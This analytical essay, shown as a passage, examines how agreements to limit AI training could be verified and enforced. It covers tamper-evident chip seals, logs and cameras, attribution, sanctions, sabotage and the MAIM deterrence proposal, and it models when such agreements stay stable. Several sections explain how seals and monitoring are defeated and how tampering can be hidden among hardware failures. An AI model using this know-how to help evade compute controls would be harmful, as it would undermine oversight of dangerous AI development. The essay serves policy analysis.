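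Petrie and Aarne describe two weaknesses. Generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors. The key also passes through wires and registers each time the chip uses it, and an attacker might read it there with a fine probe or a laser. The attacker could then forge clean attestations for a chip with a hole in its case. The designer can reduce this risk by placing those wires where nobody can reach them without destroying the mesh.

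The Los Alamos team used the same principle in what it called "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal has to store evidence of opening until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to erase it or fit a new seal. An anti-evidence seal stores secret information and erases it when opened, so the attacker has no evidence to erase and does not know what information to counterfeit. One prototype, the Time Trap, contained less than $8 of parts. When somebody opened the container, the seal displayed the time and a code for that minute, and erased all future codes. Reporting the code also proved that the inspector had checked the seal. However, the team was testing its own invention, and Johnston expects that attackers will always be able to defeat any seal.

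### Power logs and cameras

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping a log of when a chip is powered off. The chip would need its own clock and would have to send signed entries off site regularly, because otherwise the owner could destroy the log along with the chip. An attacker with the signing key could forge the log, and one who managed to tamper with the chip while it was running would leave no entry. Maintenance and power cuts also produce the same entries as tampering.

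Johnston, Warner and colleagues proposed a monitor that periodically sends a short, unpredictable "All OK" signal and stops when it detects an intrusion, so that silence serves as the alarm. An attacker can block a conventional alarm but cannot easily imitate the "All OK" signal without the secret used to generate it. Petrie and Aarne suggest the same approach for accelerators, with an investigation of every chip that fails to report on schedule.

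Cameras record who went to which rack and when, and most data centres already have them. They cannot show what a technician does inside a server, and the host can block the view, cut the power or feed old footage to the recorder. A camera that signs each image makes it harder to substitute false images, but the camera itself then needs protection from tampering. In 2005 the Los Alamos team found that nuclear monitoring equipment, including surveillance hardware, rarely had any significant tamper detection.

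### What happened when experts attacked seals

Seals are the only one of these mechanisms publicly tested in large numbers. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) covers 244 designs, from cheap mechanical seals to electronic ones that cost 10,000 times as much. Johnston's team devised 393 attacks and defeated every design with tools almost anyone could get. The table gives the results for the fastest attack on each seal, carried out by one practised person.

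| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack on another seal | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to think of the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

More expensive seals were barely harder to defeat, since each extra dollar added about 0.3 seconds to the attack. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a page about the same tests, states that about 19 percent of the designs (about 46) play a role in nuclear safeguards.

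If every chip in the 100,000-chip fleet had its own seal of average quality, one person could defeat them all in about 2,300 hours, and ten people could do it in six working weeks. At the mean marginal cost, the materials would come to $62,000. Unlocking the fleet costs $2 billion, so hiding the tampering would add very little to a state's total expense.

The tests are weaker evidence about what inspectors would notice. Only 7 percent of the attacks, about 28, went through rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. For 34 percent, the team had no users to test with, so it relied on its own judgement. In the remaining cases it ran informal tests, demonstrated the attack, or described it until the users agreed that it would work. The results therefore do not measure q, the chance that an inspector recognises a tampered chip, but they make a high value hard to defend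 for ordinary seals under ordinary inspection. If the state had tampered with a tenth of its chips, inspectors would have to sample 59 chips if q were one in two, but about 3,000 if q were one in a hundred.

Training could raise q considerably. Johnston judged that 60 percent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly changes in how people fit and check the seals. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks and to have handled defeated seals. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) found in an earlier round of tests, reported in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, that users almost never made such changes.

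### Several weak records together

Inspectors would not have to rely on seals alone. If mechanism i reveals a break with probability qᵢ, and the mechanisms fail independently, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is

Q = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

A seal with a 10 percent chance of detecting tampering, a camera with a 30 percent chance and a power log with a 40 percent chance would together have about a 62 percent chance. Petrie and Aarne concede that people can apparently break some Cold War seals, but think layered defences would make it hard to do this to a large share of a data centre unnoticed.

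But the host can make all three mechanisms fail at the same time. A staged power cut could switch off the cameras and explain the gap in the logs while technicians replace the seals. The three together would then protect little better than the best one alone. Designers can avoid this by giving each mechanism its own power supply and sending the records to different places.

### From a trace to a responsible state

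A damaged chip proves only that somebody opened it. Attribution means establishing who broke the chip, to a standard others accept. This requires a registered chip, a known custodian, an unbroken record and a finding that others can check.

Registration gives every chip an identity that inspectors can verify, preferably a key inside the chip and not just a printed number. Ansari thinks such registries could work in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made chips on advanced processes (below 14 nanometres) in 2023. The registry must also name the party responsible for each chip, and both parties to a transfer should sign for it.

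A location check can support the registry. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check can confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region but not the right building, and it fails if an attacker has copied the chip's key to another machine.

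The record narrows down when a chip was opened. If inspectors found it intact on 1 March and opened on 30 March, whoever had custody during those four weeks has to explain it. An agreement could make the custodian answerable for any chip opened in its care, no matter who opened it. Inspectors would then not have to prove that a minister gave the order, which they could almost never do. This makes attribution easier than it usually is after a cyberattack, where the attacker works remotely through other people's computers.

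Governments that distrust the accuser need to be able to repeat the test. The opened chip is good evidence because several laboratories can examine it. When inspectors send samples off site under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least two approved laboratories analyse them. A chip agreement could choose laboratories from rival blocs.

All four parts have to work. If each is 90 percent reliable and they fail independently, the chance of an attribution that others accept is about 66 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest that when the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then demand more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A shutdown would be particularly useful for AI because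 a paused run makes no progress while experts debate the evidence.

### Missing chips and borrowed custodians

The easiest way for an owner to hide tampering is to keep the chip from being inspected, by reporting it lost in transit, stolen or destroyed in a fire. The agreement therefore needs a small allowance for lost chips, above which every missing chip counts as opened. Otherwise, reporting an opened chip missing would always be safer than repairing its seal.

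Private middlemen create another gap. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers with advanced AI technology to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). On paper, the servers belonged to a company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports allegations that about $500 million worth of the servers went to China in three weeks of April and May 2025, while thousands of dummy servers stood in the company's warehouse. At $50,000 per chip, that would be about 10,000 accelerators.

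Before a Commerce Department check that December, two of the alleged conspirators used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and labels and put them back on while working on the dummies, according to the indictment described in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). One of them, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges. It values the whole scheme at $2.5 billion.

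Those dummies could have passed a registry check based on printed numbers, but a signed reply from each chip would have exposed them immediately, because a replica has no key. Cameras also helped, as prosecutors say surveillance footage shows the work with the hair dryer. But the charges became public about ten months after the spring shipments, more than twice the 145 days that 100,000 H100s would need for the training run in the earlier example. Naming the middlemen also does not establish who used the servers in China, or whether any official asked for them. A state that wanted to break governed chips could use such middlemen to keep its name out of the custody record.

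### Staged evidence and secret intelligence

Evidence of tampering can be faked, just as evidence of compliance can. If custodians are answerable for every opened chip, a rival might frame them by bribing a technician to damage some seals or by slipping a few opened chips into a delivery. A guilty state would also claim to have been framed. The number of opened chips helps to tell the two cases apart. An intruder might plant ten, but could hardly open 10,000 in another country's data centre without the owner noticing. Inspectors should therefore be cautious about blaming the custodian for a handful of damaged chips, and much less so for thousands.

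Intelligence agencies may learn of a break before inspectors do, through an informer or an intercepted message, but be unable to say how they know. Baker and colleagues list this as a disadvantage of national intelligence, which is harder for third parties to verify. Past errors also give third parties reason to doubt it. Much of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons that US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented to the UN Security Council in February 2003 turned out to be wrong.

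A government can sometimes avoid the problem by telling inspectors where to look without revealing its source. The accusation would then depend on what inspectors found in the server rather than on the tip. This works only if inspectors have the right to examine a particular chip at short notice and the host cannot tell from their choice who informed on it.

### How much tampering honest failures could hide

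AI hardware breaks so often that a dead chip or an opened server is not suspicious in itself. Meta's Llama 3 training run, mentioned earlier, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced about 78 percent of them, or roughly 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate per chip, a fleet of 100,000 would have about 37 hardware interruptions a day. If each one stopped a chip's "All OK" signal, inspectors would have about 37 alarms a day to investigate even if nobody was cheating.

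A state could hide some tampering among these repairs. Suppose that each hardware failure gives the owner an excuse to open one chip, and that inspectors can estimate a fleet's normal failure rate only to within 20 percent. The owner can then open 20 percent more chips than normal failures would explain without standing out. The table shows how long it would take to open 100,000 chips this way.

| Size of fleet | Honest failures in 30 days | Extra openings that would not stand out | Time to open 100,000 chips |
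|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,100 | 220 | 37 years |
| 1 million | 11,100 | 2,200 | 3.7 years |
| 5 million | 55,400 | 11,100 | 9 months |

A state that needs to unlock only a small share of a very large fleet can therefore easily pass off its tampering as hardware failure, which would be difficult if it had to unlock most of a small fleet. The largest owners of compute can hide tampering most easily this way, and they are also the ones a chip agreement would most need to restrain.

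These figures favor the cheat, because many hardware faults involve cables, memory or power supplies and give no reason to open an accelerator's enclosure. Better records would also reduce the 20 percent margin. Petrie and Aarne suggest building spare accelerators into a sealed enclosure, so that it keeps working after a few fail and nobody has to open it. Technicians could replace the whole unit and send the old one to a jointly run workshop.

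The tamper sensors would also produce false alarms. If a mesh wrongly reported an intrusion once per thousand years of operation, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have 100 false alarms a year. A laboratory could examine 100 chips, but a sensor ten times less reliable would send it 1,000. If each alarm also destroyed a $50,000 chip, the owner would lose $5 million a year in the first case and $50 million in the second. Petrie and Aarne want false positives to be rare but don't say how rare. A design that only records tampering can tolerate more false alarms than one that destroys the chip.

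### When the state does not hide the break

Tamper evidence works against a covert violation, in which the state wants to stay in the agreement and keep its benefits. In an open violation, the state expels the inspectors, cuts the seals and opens its chips, so the traces only confirm a violation that is already known. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend tamper-evident enclosures, which keep lasting traces of an intrusion, against covert attackers and tamper-responsive ones, which disable the accelerator, against open attackers.

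Records still have some use when a state violates openly. If 100,000 chips stop sending their signals on the same morning, other governments know the date and approximate scale of the violation, and can estimate when a training run might end. A state that starts covertly can also switch to open violation once inspectors detect it. If they detect it on day 90 of a 145-day run, the state may decide to continue for the remaining 55 days.

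North Korea did something similar in December 2002 at its Yongbyon nuclear reactor, where the IAEA had kept seals and cameras since the 1990s. It cut the seals, obstructed the cameras and ordered the inspectors to leave. The agency knew almost at once what had happened and who was responsible. North Korea then extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

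## Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment

Detection at Yongbyon was prompt, but no other government removed the plutonium or imposed a penalty severe enough to make North Korea surrender it. A state considering breaking governed chips will also want to know what other governments could do once they found out.

Defenders can discourage an attack in two ways, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished in a 1959 monograph and again in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to achieve its aim. Deterrence by punishment means threatening the attacker with harm afterward, whether or not the attack succeeds. The economist Thomas Schelling drew a similar line in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, observing that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as armies, while a threat of pain works only on someone with something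 to lose.

Tamper resistance is a form of denial, because a chip that destroys itself when opened obstructs even a government that does not care about sanctions. Retaliation is mostly punishment, and inspection can support either. If inspectors discover a breach early, other governments may be able to stop the training run, but if the model is already finished, they can only punish the state. Snyder accepted that denial and punishment overlap. Bombing a data centre, for example, ends the training run and also punishes the state by destroying expensive hardware.

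Snyder considered denial more believable than punishment. Yamashita summarises his reasons in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. A defender is very likely to use forces that block an attack, and the attacker can estimate the losses they would cause. Punishment threatens much greater damage, but the defender may hesitate to carry it out for fear of similar retaliation.

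### How large the penalty has to be

Let V be the value of the compute to the state, C the cost of the attack, d the chance that others detect it, and S the penalty the state expects if they do. Suppose first that detection always comes in time for other governments to stop the gain. The state then gets V only if it escapes detection, pays C in any case, and pays S if caught. Its expected profit is (1 − d)V − C − dS, so the attack is a bad bargain when

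S > [(1 − d)V − C] / d

If detection comes too late, the state keeps V even when caught. Its expected profit is V − C − dS, and the condition becomes

S > (V − C) / d

In the worked example, V is $30 billion and C is $2 billion. If d is 0.9, the penalty has to exceed about $1.1 billion when detection is timely and about $31 billion when it is late.

Yamashita reproduces a similar inequality by the political scientist Alexander George, which in this notation is roughly dS > (1 − d)V. George assumed that an aggressor benefits only if nobody retaliates. That is reasonable for an army that others can push back, but not for a state that has already copied a finished model to several places.

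The table gives the required penalty for other values of V and d, with C still at $2 billion.

| Value to the state | Chance of detection | Penalty needed, timely | Penalty needed, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 50% | None | $2 billion |
| $3 billion | 90% | None | $1.1 billion |
| $30 billion | 50% | $26 billion | $56 billion |
| $30 billion | 90% | $1.1 billion | $31 billion |
| $30 billion | 99% | None | $28 billion |
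| $300 billion | 90% | $31 billion | $331 billion |
| $300 billion | 99% | $1 billion | $301 billion |

Late punishment has the same weakness as a high cost to break. Both must grow with V, the prize's value to the attacker, which other governments cannot measure and which may be enormous. Better detection hardly helps, since raising d from 90 to 99 percent lowers the late penalty needed to deter an attack only from $31 billion to $28 billion. Timely denial reduces the expected value of the prize. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of being stopped, a $30 billion prize is worth only $300 million to them, which is less than the attack costs, so no penalty is needed.

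Most real cases would fall between these two. Let g be the share of V that the state keeps after others detect the break, either because they act late or because their response sometimes fails. The required penalty is then the penalty for a timely response plus g·V. If other governments halt a 145-day training run halfway and the unfinished model has half the value of a finished one, S has to exceed about $16 billion. The required penalty rises by $3 billion for each additional tenth of V that the state keeps.

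S also depends on how likely the state thinks other governments are to carry out their threat. If it sees only a one-in-four chance, those governments have to threaten about $124 billion to produce an expected penalty of $31 billion.

A penalty should also leave a cheating state some reason to stop. Suppose inspectors catch a state on day 90, when the unfinished model is worth $15 billion to it and the finished one would be worth $30 billion. The $2 billion is gone whatever the state does next, so it will compare the $15 billion it would gain by finishing with the extra penalty for doing so. If the penalty is the same either way, it will finish the run. Other governments therefore have to reserve a penalty of more than $15 billion for finishing the run and convince the state that they won't impose it if the run stops.

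Late punishment may also become impossible. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem" with promises of restraint, in which incentives strong enough to bind a country today may not bind it once AI has made it far more powerful. Threats have the same problem, because a state that had won a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to accept the penalty.

### What other governments could do

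The table rates six responses to a large state that has broken its chips. The ratings are judgements, and the evidence for them follows.

| Response | Speed | Credibility | Harm to those who respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking operating licences | Days to months | High, if licences lapse by default | Moderate |
| Ending chip supply and servicing | Months to years | Fairly high | Lost sales |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Mixed | High if the violator has a large economy |
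| Matching the build-up | Days with idle capacity, otherwise a year or more | High | Expense and a renewed race |
| Sabotage | Days to months, if prepared | Moderate | Retaliation in kind |
| Military force | Hours to days | Low against a nuclear power | Possibly catastrophic |

Because operating licences expire, the licensing authority can punish a violator without taking any action, which makes the threat more credible. Yamashita notes that Snyder saw American troops on the border in Europe as a tripwire that made nuclear retaliation more credible. Automatic expiry could serve a similar purpose. With three-month licences and evenly spread renewals, half of the violator's locked chips would stop within 45 days and the rest within 90.

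Revocation has no effect on chips already unlocked, so it punishes a state by disabling the rest. A state with five million governed chips that unlocked 100,000 would lose the use of the other 4.9 million, worth about $69 billion a year at $2 an hour, and its losses would pass $31 billion in under six months. A state with only 200,000 chips that unlocked half of them would lose $1.4 billion a year, which is little compared with a $30 billion gain. A class break removes the penalty altogether, because the state can unlock every chip before anyone revokes a licence.

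**Supply and servicing.** Nuclear suppliers have tried cutting off a violator. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. India's nuclear power programme fell years behind schedule, but India kept the option of building nuclear weapons, and in 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to trade with it again.

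A cut-off would probably hurt an AI programme sooner than it hurt India's reactors. Chips are useful at the frontier for roughly three years, so a state that could not replace them would fall behind. But a training run takes months, so a violator could finish one before the cut-off hurt it, and a violator with its own chip factories might not need foreign suppliers. Servicing bans can take effect faster. When the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories in October 2022, equipment makers withdrew staff from the memory-chip company YMTC within days, although YMTC kept producing with the machines it had.

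The best-known survey of sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues (2007), counted at least partial success in 34 percent of 204 episodes. The rate was about 50 percent when the goal was a modest policy change and 31 percent when it was to weaken a country's military. These figures may be too high, since Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition and accepted only 5 of its 40 reported successes.

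Sanctions on Iran were large enough but slow. The Security Council first imposed them in December 2006, more than four years after the world learned of the plant at Natanz. Severe oil sanctions in 2012 roughly halved Iran's exports from about 2.5 million barrels a day. At $100 a barrel, the lost exports cost Iran over $40 billion a year, more than the late penalty in the example. Iran accepted temporary limits in November 2013 and a full agreement in 2015. A state that expected sanctions on this timetable could train several generations of models before the sanctions did serious economic damage.

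Quick punishment does not guarantee success either. The Security Council sanctioned North Korea five days after its first nuclear test, and North Korea has tested five more bombs since. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, roughly ten times the penalty in the example, but Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine.

All these cases involve governments that had already decided to accept the punishment. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that non-proliferation sanctions work mainly by discouraging states that depend on American trade and aid from starting a weapons programme at all. If he is right, sanctions are more effective than the visible record suggests. But his argument also implies that sanctions deter dependent countries best, and the states most able to break a fleet of governed chips are the least dependent on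 others.

Governments also lift sanctions when their priorities change. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998, and lifted most of the remaining measures in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Punishing a large economy harms the punisher even more. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China responded with tariffs of its own and restrictions on rare-earth exports that disrupted foreign car factories. Both governments cut their tariffs within about a month. That was a trade dispute, not a response to cheating, but a coalition trying to sanction China or the United States over AI chips would face similar pressure at home.

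**Matching.** If a state wants compute to get ahead of its rivals, the rivals can reduce V by expanding their own compute. If rivals who detect a break can cancel 80 percent of its strategic value this way, g is 0.2, and the penalty needed for the remainder is about $7 billion instead of $31 billion. The threat is credible because a government that fears falling behind would want to expand anyway. Matching is also quick if governments hold chips in reserve or can lift limits on the ones they have, whereas a new data centre usually takes more than a year to build.

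However, matching abandons the limits the agreement was meant to protect. It works well if those limits existed to keep the balance of power, but badly if they existed because the models themselves were dangerous.

### Sabotage and military force

Sabotage has delayed weapons programmes without ending them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied operations against Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. Norwegian commandos destroyed the heavy-water equipment at Vemork in February 1943, but the plant was producing again within months. The Stuxnet computer worm, which American and Israeli agencies reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them, and analysts still disagree about how much time it lost.

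A delay of several months matters more in AI, where a training run may take 145 days and the chips lose value in the meantime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes methods that escalate from cyberattacks to poisoning a rival's models, and then to destroying data centres or chip factories.

Air strikes have a mixed record against nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret enrichment programme. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have tried again. After the attacks on Iran in June 2025, inspectors could no longer account for its enriched uranium. A strike on a data centre would face the same problem if copies of the model were already stored elsewhere.

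Destroying 100,000 chips at $50,000 each would cost the violator $5 billion. A timely strike would also prevent the gain, so this loss would be more than enough to deter the attack. If the strike came late, the same loss would be less than a sixth of the required penalty.

### The proposal to deter AI dominance by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes building deterrence on such attacks, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. But MAIM relies on pre-emption instead of retaliation (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*), so in Snyder's terms it is mainly denial.

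Critics at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, object that the threat might not deter anybody. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Under the timely condition, if sabotage adds no penalty (S is zero), the threat deters only when (1 − d)V is less than C. With V at $30 billion and C at $2 billion, rivals would have to detect and stop the project more than 93 percent of the time, or more than 99 percent if V were $300 billion. The objection is weaker when sabotage destroys expensive hardware, because the state then loses more than it would have by stopping.

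Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a state that can't be deterred. The state has to spend money protecting its data centres, which slows its research. If it continues through several rounds of escalation, its rivals learn how determined it is. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods may also push it towards safer ones. These are real benefits, but slowing a determined state achieves less than deterring it.

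Much of the debate concerns the point at which rivals should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. As an example, they note that no rival has brought down the American power grid, even though the US government has never specified which cyberattack would provoke a military response.

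Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* raises the possibility of "salami-slicing", in which a state enlarges its training runs so gradually that no single step justifies an attack. Governed chips could help because opening 10,000 sealed chips is a distinct act that inspectors can verify, whereas the automation of research happens gradually inside a company. An agreement could treat tampering as the red line, provided the state had no large supply of ungoverned chips.

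Rivals also have to be able to detect each other's progress towards superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI, identifies the related assumption that outsiders can detect and interrupt some level of progress early enough to prevent systems smarter than humans. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not improve visibility, but a policy of attacking early would make each mistaken intelligence assessment more harmful.

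In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since they are only months apart. They also argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state whose project might fail has reason to hesitate even if it could not identify the saboteur. That is a good answer for denial, but they also want early, limited attacks to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous fault in a data centre would not send that signal. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that covert attacks weaken threats of punishment because the victim may not know whom to punish, so the saboteur may feel safer attacking.

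Delaney estimates the chance that the whole mechanism would work if China wanted to stop an American project. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China expects a superintelligent America to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 percent. This result is sensitive to its inputs, since three probabilities of 80 percent would give 51 percent and three of 50 percent would give about 13 percent, but the estimate is still useful for showing how many separate things have to go as planned.

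The proposal also conflicts with efforts to secure AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even want companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals could watch their work and disrupt it with cyberattacks instead of missiles. But weak security also lets rivals steal the model. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

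Some researchers at RAND would rather make such attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops them first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience is also a form of denial, but it reduces what a rival can gain from a lead instead of preventing the lead. If it worked, V would fall, and other governments could protect an agreement on chips with smaller penalties.

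### Escalation with a nuclear-armed violator

A state that punishes a nuclear power could lose more than is at stake in a single fleet of chips. A response is worth carrying out only if the value of stopping the violator exceeds the chance of nuclear war multiplied by the punisher's loss in that war. If that loss is an illustrative $100 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of war means an expected loss of $100 billion. A government that valued stopping the violation at $30 billion would not accept a risk above about one in 3,300. The violator can do the same calculation, so it has reason to treat a threat of air strikes as a bluff.

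A government that expected to lose its independence would value stopping the violator much more. Patell and Guest suggest that a state might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its survival. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. There is some historical evidence of restraint. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, even though China had no bomb until October 1964.

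Cold War strategists called a further difficulty the stability-instability paradox. Yamashita summarises it with Robert Jervis's account of Snyder's argument that if both sides are sure neither will start a nuclear war, each feels freer to provoke the other at lower levels. A nuclear power might break its chips because it expected no military response. Its rivals might sabotage its data centres for the same reason, and the two sides could then escalate step by step though neither had planned to.

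Hendrycks and Khoja favour gradual escalation because it gives both sides chances to stop. But it takes time, and a state 60 days from finishing a model may prefer to absorb a few cyberattacks. A coalition facing a nuclear-armed violator would therefore have to rely mainly on licences, supply and matching. These responses are believable because they carry less risk of war, but none of them can reliably stop a training run on chips the state has already unlocked.

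### When the power to switch off chips is itself a threat

Refusing to renew operating licences is the safest of these responses for the punisher, but other states have good reason to fear it, because whoever holds that power can shut down a rival's AI services during a trade dispute or at the start of a war. For a fleet of five million chips, a shutdown would cost about $190 million a day in rental value at $2 per chip per hour, before counting the harm to the hospitals, banks and armed forces that depended on the fleet. In a crisis, a government might refuse renewal early because it feared that its rival would soon be able to run the chips without a licence.

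China has already objected to much weaker mechanisms. In July 2025, after members of the US Congress proposed location tracking for exported AI chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

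Hendrycks and colleagues discuss remote deactivation and joint off-switches. A joint switch would prevent one government from acting alone, but it would also let the violator or its ally veto the punishment. If the violator had no vote, the remaining governments could abuse the power together. Voting rules also would not protect against the hidden licensing flaws that worry Aarne and Petrie.

Designers could make the switch less dangerous by having the loss of a licence block chips from joining large training runs but let them continue to serve existing models. A wrongful shutdown would then do far less damage, and a government would have less reason to refuse governed chips. But the penalty would also shrink. If only a fifth of the value of the 4.9 million locked chips came from large training runs, revocation would cost the violator about $14 billion a year instead of $69 billion, and the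 losses would take more than two years to reach the $31 billion that late punishment requires.

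## When a chip-based agreement between rivals stays stable

Two rivals that both run governed chips can respond to cheating without sanctions or air strikes, because each can stop obeying the rules as soon as the other does. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals covers detection but not what response would deter a violation. Aarne and Petrie address that question with a small model of two states or blocs that have already agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep the agreement or secretly defect, for instance by unlocking chips for a forbidden training run. Once one side discovers that the other has defected, it abandons the agreement too, and both race without limits.

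### The stability condition

Aarne and Petrie measure everything against the value of keeping the agreement, which they set at 1. U(W) is the value of winning the race, so a U(W) of 2 means that a state values victory twice as highly as the agreement. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins if no catastrophe occurs. Losing is worth zero, the same as catastrophe. The first defector can therefore expect

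U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D)

and neither state gains by defecting while this product is below 1.

In their main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10 percent. The agreement then holds if P(W|D) is below 0.74, so a state would need nearly three-to-one odds of winning for defection to be worthwhile. They base the 10 percent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. An uncontrolled race would presumably be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

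The table gives the highest P(W|D) at which the agreement holds for other values.

| U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% | P(doom) = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 | Any |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 | Any below 1 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

If the two sides are evenly matched, even instant detection leaves the first defector a 50 percent chance of winning. No inspection system can then meet a limit below 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the condition gives

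U(W) < 2 / (1 − P(doom))

At a P(doom) of 10 percent, no speed of detection can stabilise the agreement once U(W) exceeds about 2.2. This figure follows from Aarne and Petrie's model, though they do not state it.

Aarne and Petrie's ceiling of 1.5 for U(W) is low. They estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that values territory and other resources in proportion to their amount. For example, a state that controls a third of all resources under the agreement would triple its share by winning, so its U(W) would be 3. Even with instant detection, the agreement would then stay stable only if P(doom) exceeded one in three. At a U(W) of 10, P(doom) would have to exceed 80 percent. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between this range and a U(W) near 1, which would suit a state that mostly wants to keep what it has. Much of their optimism depends on that choice, and therefore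 on what leaders believe about decisive advantage.

The inequality implies that the agreement is stable, whatever the defector's odds, if P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W). The paper mistakenly gives this threshold as 1/U(W). For a U(W) of 3, the threshold is 67 percent, not 33 percent.

The condition leaves out the cost of breaking the chips, but including it changes little. If winning is worth $3 trillion more than keeping the agreement and U(W) is 1.5, the agreement is worth $6 trillion. A $50 billion break would cost less than 1 percent of the agreement's value and would raise the limit on P(W|D) only from 0.741 to 0.747.

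### How inspections limit the head start

P(W|D) depends on how long the defector can work before its rival responds. Nobody has measured this relationship, so this example assumes that each month of head start adds five percentage points to an even chance of winning. At a P(doom) of 10 percent, the agreement stays stable only if the head start is no longer than 4.8 months when U(W) is 1.5, or 1.1 months when U(W) is 2. Detecting the violation, confirming it and restarting the rival's own programme must all fit within that limit.

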